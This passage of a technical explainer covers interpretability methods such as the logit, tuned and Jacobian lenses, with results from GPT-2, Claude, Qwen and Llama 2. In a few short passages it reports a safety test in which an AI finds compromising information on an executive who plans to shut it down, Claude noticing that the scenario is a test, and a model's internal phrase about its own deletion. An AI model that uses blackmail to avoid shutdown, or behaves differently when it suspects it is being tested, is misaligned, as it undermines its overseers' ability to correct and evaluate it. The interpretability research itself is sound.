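An agent that keeps revising its label can do better still. In *From Input to Output* (2026), such an agent scored 66.7% on outputs, compared with 27.8% for labels based only on token changes. However, the agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, while the simpler method used fewer than 5,000.

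Amplification is limited as evidence because it shows what happens when a researcher forces a feature to a high value, which the model may rarely or never do by itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that their methods can describe only features that tokens from the model's vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks position in a text, for instance, may not promote any particular words.

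## The logit lens: reading GPT-2's middle layers as words

The labels based on projected tokens rely on a trick that became popular through a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. GPT-2 turns a vector into word probabilities only once, after its last layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same step to vectors from the middle layers and found that the results often made sense. The post calls this the logit lens, after "logit", the usual term for a token's score before the softmax. (A reader later pointed out that a paper called *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier.)

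Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the formula, which with the softmax written out is

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The model already contains these parts, so the lens needs no training. The lens leaves out what the later layers would add to h, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at this layer.

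### What the layers of GPT-2 looked like

The post's main example uses the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input text comes from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

In the first few layers, the top token was often nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a word of roughly the right kind. The guesses then improved and were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". The lens also shows the model's mistakes, because it follows the model's own prediction. After "175", it gave "million" and then a comma, but the real text continues with "billion".

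The early layers almost never read as the input word, as they would if GPT-2 gradually turned the input into the output. Nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards the input almost immediately. Readers then suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output, and by that measure the jump away from the input was much smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high out of about 50,000.

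In another test, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's list only in the last layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" until then, but that record did not appear at the top of the list. According to the post, the lens shows only some of the information in the activations.

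### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, and its vocabulary has three tokens with the directions cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and seven (0, 1). We leave out the normalization. To score a token, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the state and add up the results. For the state (2, 0.5):

cat: 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

dog: 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9

seven: 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

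The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, which seems like a sensible reading of a state related to pets.

The state (−1, −1) points away from every word. The scores are −1, −1.4 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.37, 0.25 and 0.37, so "cat" and "seven" still tie for the highest probability. The softmax only compares the scores with one another, and its probabilities have to add up to 1. The lens therefore always returns words, whether or not the state is about any of them.

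The even spread of probabilities is a hint that something is wrong, but normalization can remove this hint. If it gives every vector the same length, a tiny state such as (0.02, 0.005) gets the same reading as (2, 0.5).

Something like this seems to happen in recent models too. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows the logit lens's top token at every layer of Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral. At the first word of two texts, "Monday" in one and "The" in the other, the lens gave the fragment "Krie" at every layer from 8 to 21. Those states probably had little to do with "Krie". The lens did better at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", where it gave "Arias" at layer 7, "city" from layer 19 to 24, and "Paris" from layer 25 on, except for one layer where it gave a row of underscores.

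### Why the trick can work

A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 in a form that the lens cannot read. Nostalgebraist's example is a model in which each layer first rotates the vector. In our small model, a quarter turn takes (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2). The lens then gives "seven" a probability of 0.72 and "cat" 0.06. This reading is wrong even though the rotation loses no information, since turning the vector back recovers the original.

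The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the vector, so leaving the directions as they are is easier than rotating them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

Belrose and colleagues later found evidence for this picture of gradual change in Pythia-6.9B. They removed its 32 layers one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

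The shared stream also makes the scores easy to take apart. If the last vector is a sum, each token's score is a sum as well (setting the normalization aside):

score = w·x₀ + w·(what layer 1 adds) + w·(what layer 2 adds) + …

where w is the token's row in the unembedding and x₀ is the embedding. A logit-lens score is the running total up to the chosen layer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this to study grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", the smallest GPT-2 scored "has" 3.1 points above "have", which made "has" about 22 times as likely, since e³·¹ ≈ 22. They split this difference by layer and by input word and found that the model relied on "report", the word that the verb has to agree with.

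### GPT-Neo and the tuned lens

The logit lens worked much worse on other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer in place. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens was biased. Averaged over a large sample of text, it gave some tokens much more probability than the model's final output did, and others much less. They measured the gap between the two averages in bits, where 0 means the averages are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B was 0.0068 bits. So a word may rise up the list from one layer to the next because the lens's bias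 against it is shrinking, rather than because of evidence for it in the text.

Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a learned "translator" for each layer, made up of a matrix A and a vector b:

p = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

The matrix A corrects for directions that differ between this layer and the final one. In our example, the right A would rotate vectors back by a quarter turn. The vector b accounts for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero.

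The language model itself stays fixed while the translators learn to match its final output. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final probabilities and the lens's probabilities,

Σ p_final(token) × log(p_final(token) / p_lens(token))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. This is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training took 250 steps, less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

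The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It gave interpretable predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens had failed. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with only a modest loss. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made from it.

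The researchers then checked whether the lens and the model depended on the same information. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens and erased them one at a time from the model's activations. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

A later criticism, made in the tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, is that the tuned lens skips ahead to the output because it is trained to match the model's next-token prediction. Suppose a state at layer 10 represents "France" and "capital", and the model doesn't compute "Paris" until layer 20. A translator could learn that this combination usually leads to "Paris" and give that word at layer 10. The reading would predict the output well but misdescribe what layer 10 represents.

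The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct next word. This should make it less likely to produce answers that the model never reaches, but it could still produce an answer at an earlier layer than the model does. The erasure test can't rule this out, since "France" would affect the output of both the lens and the model. The Jacobian lens, a newer method, replaces the translator with a correction based on how small changes to the state affect the last layer, averaged over many texts.

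### Reading the weights instead of the activations

Vocabulary projection also works on a model's weights, which are the same for every text, so the results don't depend on a test corpus.

An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each of its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Unlike the strengths m, the value vectors v don't depend on the input. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied value vectors by the output embedding matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For one vector in GPT-2, these included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

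Adding mv to a state multiplies each token's probability by e raised to the power of m(w·v), before rescaling. In our three-word model, take m = 1 and v = (0, 1), the direction for "seven". Adding v to the state (2, 0.5) multiplies "seven" by 2.7, "dog" by 1.8 and "cat" by 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.19 for "seven", 0.51 for "dog" and 0.31 for "cat". The vector's top word is "seven", but its main effect is to move "dog" ahead of "cat". A list of top tokens therefore shows what a vector promotes in general, not necessarily what it changes in a particular sentence.

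The researchers asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of each of 120 value vectors from GPT-2. The students fitted 37% of the tokens into a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. For patterns of meaning, the figures were 25% and 4%. GPT-2's value vectors had a clearer advantage over random vectors than BERT's neurons had over random directions, although most of the tokens fitted no pattern.

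To test some of these readings, they also picked ten value vectors that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and amplified them while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended projection to all of a model's weights, including those in attention. In one experiment, they trained the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then projected the changes in the weights. The top tokens often included words of praise or criticism, such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Oddly, this worked for the weights that respond to the residual stream but not for those that write to it, such as the value vectors.

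It's unclear how far these results extend to larger models. Belrose and colleagues automatically scored each projected list of tokens by how similar its tokens were. Most of the attention directions they plotted for a small Pythia model scored no better than random ones, but a minority scored much higher. In preliminary tests on larger models, both lenses appeared to do poorly.

### Splitting a token's score into features

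Tokens also don't match meanings one to one. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding, so its score alone can't show whether a state is about insects or software. "London" and the Chinese word for London have separate rows. In September 2026, He and colleagues introduced the Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), which explains lens scores in terms of features that many tokens share.

In our three-word model, the direction for "dog" is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1). Its score of 1.9 in the state (2, 0.5) is the sum of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from the first direction and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the second.

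To find such directions in a real model, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding instead of on activations. It expresses each row w as

w = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

where μ is the average row, the d's are the shared directions, the z's are their strengths in this row (nearly all zero), and r is the part that the autoencoder misses. Multiplying everything by the state h splits the token's score:

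h·w = h·μ + z₁(h·d₁) + z₂(h·d₂) + … + h·r

The parts add up exactly to the score, and the last part is the amount the features don't explain. When we compare two tokens, the h·μ terms cancel.

The logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect" for the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The features accounted for 20.43 points, leaving −0.06 unexplained. The features that contributed most were for software defects. One had "defect" and "flaw" among its top tokens, and another had "crash" and "panic".

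The researchers compared SRP with six simpler methods on 8,009 score differences from six models. They counted a difference as covered if the reconstruction favored the right token and was off by less than half. SRP covered 72% to 81% of the differences, depending on the model, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best simpler method. Its median error was 10.1%, compared with 28.9% for the best simpler method overall.

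SRP could also tell word senses apart. For each sense of a word, the researchers chose the eight features that best distinguished it in training examples, then used them to classify new sentences. Average accuracy in three models was 90%, 92% and 80%, compared with 41% to 42% when they chose the features using shuffled labels.

When the researchers replaced the unembedding for the whole vocabulary with SRP's reconstruction, the top token stayed the same about 90% of the time in Ministral-3-8B but only 33% of the time in Gemma-4-E2B.

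The text used to fit a lens with learned corrections influences which words it gives, and SRP helps with this problem. In Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers fitted simple translators, similar to those of the tuned lens, on English and on Chinese text. Given the same states, the two versions disagreed about the top token on 24% to 94% of prompts, depending on the layer. English and Chinese Jacobian lenses disagreed on 51% of prompts at layer 26, but the same SRP feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on 75% of prompts. When a Chinese prompt asked for the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for it, but the same feature contributed most to both scores.

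The features sometimes show structure that a list of tokens would hide. In Ministral, for example, the score for "Friday" drew on one group of features for weekday names and another for the number five. But people still name these features by looking at their top tokens, as Geva and colleagues' students did with value vectors. A second training run can also divide the same score differently.

SRP also can't verify that the logit lens gives the right word. At layer 9 of Qwen3.5-2B, after "It was the best of times", the lens gives a Chinese token that means "the platform". SRP can split that token's score into features too, but the split doesn't show that the state has anything to do with platforms.

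## The Jacobian lens: how much of Claude's activity single words can name

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it used the same directions as the last one, and the tuned lens may give an answer before the model has computed it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method intended to avoid both problems. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a slight change in an activation affects what the model would say, either immediately or later. They named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models. ("Global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, in which we are conscious of whatever information is available to many brain processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything.)

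### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we change one number in an activation very slightly and let the model run as usual. Every number in the last layer's vector may change a little. Vectors at later tokens may change too, since attention carries information forward. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, and each entry is the change in one final number divided by the change in the earlier number that caused it. For very small changes, the effects of changing different numbers add up, so the same table also gives the effect of changing several numbers at once.

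Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. For every layer, they averaged over the passages, over the positions t where the change could occur, and over the positions t′ where its effect could appear:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), with t′ at or after t

To read an activation h from a new text, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps:

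p = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

If J left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. In our three-word model, the logit lens gave the wrong word, "seven", for the rotated state (−0.5, 2). If the later layers rotate vectors back by a quarter turn, J includes that rotation, so Jh is (2, 0.5) and the top word is "cat" again.

The tuned lens can learn the same correction, but the J-lens is less likely to skip ahead to the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. A tiny push is too small to set off the further computation that leads to the answer, so the Jacobian mostly shows what is already in the activation.

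To answer "red" to one test question, Claude first had to infer that the question was about Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward (the paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah".

### Why the average matters

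A Jacobian from a single text mixes up a concept with the use that the text makes of it. Here are some invented figures for how much a small push along one direction raises three words' scores:

| Text | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A story set in an attic | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A riddle whose answer is an animal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

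If we used only the first text, we would call this the "eight" direction. On average, it promotes "spider" most, so the J-lens can give "spider" for an activation from the first text, even though the model is about to say "eight". The average shows what the activation could make the model say across many situations.

Including later positions also helps. Nanda points out that when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" right away, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A method based only on the next word is less likely to find such facts. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

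Averaging also hides things. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the strength with which J responds to a direction v into three factors:

length of Jv = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later positions (ρ_τ) and across texts (ρ_c). If a direction has one effect in half the texts and exactly the opposite in the other half, ρ_c is 0 and the lens misses it, however strong each effect is. The lens therefore favors steady properties, such as the topic of a document, over properties like word type that change from word to word.

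### What counts as J-space

Every token has its own J-lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W_U J. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so with enough of these vectors one could build almost any activation. To make the idea useful, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + r

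J-space is the set of all sums of this kind, without the remainder r. An algorithm searches for the few vectors that together come closest to h.

We can try this decomposition with the original three word directions, cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and seven (0, 1). The state (1.8, 0.6) is one "cat" plus one "dog", so it lies entirely in J-space. The logit lens ranks words for every state, and for (−1, −1) it gave a tie between "cat" and "seven". But that state points away from all three words, so adding any positive amount of them makes the fit worse. The best sum is therefore zero, which means the decomposition uses no words and the whole state is remainder.

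### Turning a spider into an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention a spider, and neither does the answer, but "spider" appeared in the J-lens readings in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 and 5. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

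They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out one unstated fact to reach another. Each time, they swapped the unstated concept for a random one of the same kind and counted the swap as a success if the model's top answer changed to match. The swap worked on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

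In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept first. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at about the same depth. The same would hold for a similar possibility that Nanda considers. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the fact that it needs a capital, and get to "Paris" without identifying France.

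One vector can also serve several purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across four kinds of concept, however, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48, and swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words, but the experiment can't show which.

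### A small part with a large effect

Even when a concept has a suitable name, most of the model's representation of it lies outside J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the request "Tell me about {concept}" for many concepts. For each one, they took the activation just before the reply and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then split this vector into two parts, the sum of 16 J-lens vectors that best approximated it and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance (its squared length).

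To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in a different item, using one part of the concept vectors at a time and scaling both to the same strength. The new item reached the model's top five answers on 59% of trials with the J-space part and on 5% with the rest. Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves worked on 88% of trials. Even the 5% seems to have depended on J-space, because the rate fell to zero when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering J-space in later layers.

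The contrast was weaker for two-hop questions. With concept vectors built from a range of related prompts, the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of trials and the rest changed it on 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when J-space was held fixed, so the part outside J-space, though larger, can influence the answer mostly through J-space.

How can 7% of a vector matter so much? Variance measures how much numbers vary, and the model may make little use of numbers that vary a lot. Imagine activations with just two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the formatting of the text, and the second is 3 for a spider and −3 for an ant. If each value is equally common, the second number has

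3² / (10² + 3²) = 9 / 109 ≈ 8%

of the variance. If the later layers use only the second number to count legs, this 8% decides whether the answer is 8 or 6. Ostrow and colleagues prove the general point, also with a two-dimensional example: a direction that the averaging selects may explain arbitrarily little of the variance, or arbitrarily much.

J-space is also small when measured on whole activations from ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding J-lens vectors until another one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

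Twenty-five vectors aren't 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", Claude's readings already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were present in the readings at any moment, and just one or two in any single layer. With lists of related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list were present after the first few, including those the model hadn't read yet. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that reading activations through output tokens inflates the count, because several tokens may describe different sides of one object or scene. (Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory.)

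### Spanish text with "French" in J-space

A word can be present in J-space without the model needing it for the task at hand. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. Asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French". The swap also changed answers that depended on knowing the language:

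| Request | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| The word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| The currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |

But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the passage. Over eight passages, the swap changed the model's reports and inferences on essentially every trial but had little effect on its ability to continue the passage or detect the French sentence.

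The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all four tasks. An interpreter who saw it while the model was continuing the passage would have been right that the model had identified the language, but wrong to conclude that this was what kept the text in Spanish. Writing Spanish evidently relies on information elsewhere in the activations. (In a similar experiment on line lengths, the relevant numbers did not even appear in the readings until a question called for them.)

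Removing J-space more broadly gave a similar pattern. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The model could still judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and copy answers out of a passage. In the strongest version, which covered the most layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, and translation and summarization also got much worse. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly substitute for J-space.

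### Most features have no matching word

To find out what lies outside J-space, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. They projected each feature's direction through the J-lens and measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest.

A feature for numerical limits scored 20.9, and its top tokens included "limit" and "limits". It responded to phrases like "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to output "limit". Most features scored far lower, including one for the loop variable in code that counts downward (0.3), one for the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5) and one for section headings in academic papers (0.3). The top tokens for these three were unrelated to what the features seemed to represent. Excluding features that mainly prepare the next word, only about 15% met the researchers' threshold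 for belonging to J-space, even at the best layer.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the features outside J-space as mostly syntax and bookkeeping. A language model needs such information constantly, for example to put the page numbers in the right place in a citation. People can understand these features too. "The first digit of a page range in a citation" is clear, though no single token expresses it. This result is partly due to the test, which counts a feature as part of J-space only if a few tokens match it. A rich idea that takes a sentence to express could fail the test just as easily as a feature for page numbers.

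SAE features divide the model's activations imperfectly, as the researchers acknowledge, and labels based on activating text can be wrong. One feature's top passages were about neutron capture, the Hubble constant and a graph-algorithms conference, so "technical writing" would have been a natural label. The J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and closer inspection showed that the feature responded to hoax and April Fools' papers.

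The feature also responded to a well-known safety test in which an AI assistant finds compromising information about an executive who plans to shut it down. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28 of 50. Here the words the feature promoted were a better guide to what it represented than the subject of the passages that activated it.

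### Where one word isn't enough

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't name a concept that takes more than one token to write. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and whoever interprets the output has to notice that the two belong together. Nanda expects such mismatches to be common. For example, many models split numbers into single digits, but a model that works out 22 on the way to an answer probably has one direction for it. Nanda thinks tokens and the model's concepts overlap enough for the lens to be useful, but don't match one to one.

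The readings also don't show how words relate to one another. If a reading contains "dog", "man" and "bite", we can't tell who bit whom, though Claude may well represent that in some way.

Some readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how common these are, or whether they come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or something meaningful that people fail to recognize. In roughly the first third of the layers, most readings are uninterpretable. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words yet, or the lens may be unable to read them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) supports the second explanation with an analysis of Qwen3-8B, an open model. The J-lens replaces all the later layers with one fixed table, and the errors from this simplification grow with the distance to the last layer.

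An appendix describes two ways to get beyond single tokens. The first, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the final token. If μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the overall average and Σ describes how activations normally vary, the word's direction is

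t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The subtraction removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable.

On the shutdown test, the J-lens gave only "black", while the template lens gave "blackmail". On another question, which required the unstated concept "photosynthesis", the J-lens gave only "phot". Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping only the first tokens of their names did not. Across 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens did much worse as the hidden word got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

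Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer too early. A few words also appear near the top of many readings for no apparent reason, and someone still has to choose the vocabulary in advance.

The second method, the oracle lens, removes this last restriction. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to turn phrases into template-like directions and another to propose phrases whose directions, added together, rebuild an activation. When a user told Haiku 4.5 about taking a dangerous amount of a painkiller, the phrases included "dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" At most tokens the phrases resembled a continuation of the text, but at periods and line breaks they sometimes resembled a comment on it. In the shutdown test, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion."

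Such phrases show how words belong together, which a list of single tokens can't. But producing them requires training two extra models, and the phrases still explained only 31% of the activations' variance on average. That figure was calculated after a rescaling, which makes it hard to compare with the 10% for J-space.

### Nanda's test on Qwen

Nanda and two junior colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had early access to the paper and tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. They used only 25 passages, which should have been enough, because in Anthropic's tests ten passages produced a better lens than either of the older methods.

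They succeeded with the multilingual questions and with a task involving typing errors. Swapping words to change what the model reported had a weak effect in the right direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is weaker than Claude. The two-hop result was ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own word always worked better, so the Frenchness explanation remains possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with too many closely related pairs like France and Paris.

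The review nevertheless accepts the paper's main claim, that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. Nanda's evidence comes mostly from Claude. In one example, Claude was going to end the second line of a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "the morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well. Nanda recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, and expects it to miss some concepts and falsely detect others.

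Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, so the Qwen experiments also revealed a pattern that an English vocabulary might have hidden. Four of these tokens, which mean roughly "what does it mean", "what meaning" or "this sentence", appeared in J-lens readings of crossword clues, gibberish and lines of verse whose genre wasn't yet clear. They appeared much less often in readings of Wikipedia articles.

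To test whether these directions affect Qwen's behavior, the team pushed its activations away from them. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in a hand-picked example after the push, it praised the egg as a nutritious breakfast. Across 50 responses to each of a handful of prompts, it recognized puns and verse less often. But removing the directions had little effect, and a strong push can damage a model's performance in other ways, so Nanda calls the finding preliminary. English-speaking models may have the same concept but no single token that reveals it.

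### The failure on GPT-2

A self-described beginner who tried the J-lens on two small versions of GPT-2 got much worse results. In the version with 124 million parameters, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. In the version with 355 million, the J-lens did better at only 1 of 23 layers, where the two lenses ranked the right token 220th and 221st, a difference too small to matter.

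Those comparisons measured how highly each lens ranked GPT-2's own next-token prediction. The J-lens also does badly on this measure in Claude, where it predicts the next token worse than even the logit lens through most of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a lens that gives "spider" halfway through the question about legs has found the right intermediate concept, even though "spider" is the wrong next word. A J-lens that worked perfectly could therefore score worse than the other lenses at every layer.

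The choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation. The beginner also checked tokens up to five places ahead, which the J-lens should handle better. But in the smaller model, the J-lens gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. The gap was smaller in the larger model, but there it widened for tokens further ahead. Even this test covers only words that appear in the text, so it leaves out "spider", which never appears.

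Model size could matter too. GPT-2 may do so little multi-step reasoning between one word and the next that there are few intermediate concepts to find. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have anything like J-space, and two versions of GPT-2 are too few to show a trend. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for the J-lens to correct.

A more technical cause is that a few extreme activations can distort an average. GPT-2 has some very large ones, and leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. The J-lens still did worse at every layer. Nanda's team skipped the first four tokens in Qwen for a similar reason. A fairer test would use two-hop questions that GPT-2 can answer, and check whether the lens finds the unstated concept and whether swapping that concept changes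 the answer.

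## English words inside Llama 2 when it works in other languages

Vocabulary projection often gives English words for a model's middle layers even when the prompt and the answer are both in another language. One explanation is that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. Another is that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language, and the directions for these concepts are closest to those of English tokens. Vocabulary projection would give an English word such as "flower" in either case, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

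### From "fleur" to the Chinese for "flower"

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese 0.13%, which was still 2.6 billion tokens. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur", and the model had to supply 花, the Chinese for "flower". In another task, the model had to fill in the missing word of a Chinese sentence.

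The researchers used 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could tell which language a reading belonged to. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final answer, which would have hidden any detour through English.

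The three sizes of Llama 2 gave similar results. Neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the researchers distinguished three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Alignment with token directions | Leading language |
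|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the lens spreads probability almost evenly across tokens in the first phase. The third column measures how well an activation lines up with the vocabulary's directions, relative to how well those directions line up with one another. At 20%, most of the activation has no effect on the lens's scores.

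Wendler and colleagues suggest that the first phase assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning, the second works in a "concept space", and the third turns the concept into a word in the required language. They conclude that the model's common language consists of concepts that are biased toward English, not of English itself.

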